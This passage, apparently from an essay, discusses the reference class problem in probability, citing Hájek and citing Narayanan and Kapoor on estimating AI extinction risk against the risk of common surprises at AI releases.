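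Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the reference class problem affect all interpretations of probability, including the one on which a probability only expresses a person's degree of belief. That interpretation may seem not to need a reference class, but someone who bases a belief on evidence still has to decide which past cases are relevant.

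Narayanan and Kapoor say the lack of a reference class for AI extinction is a matter of degree, since no event has one clearly correct class. The objection is much weaker for common surprises, because forecasters can compare this year's estimate with next year's count and then correct the estimate. Different reference classes may also support the same decision. If a response team is worth paying for whenever the chance of a surprise exceeds 5%, the company with 20 past releases should pay for it whether the chance is 10% or 50%. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction can't as easily ignore the difference between a 1 in 10,000 chance and a 1 in 6 chance.
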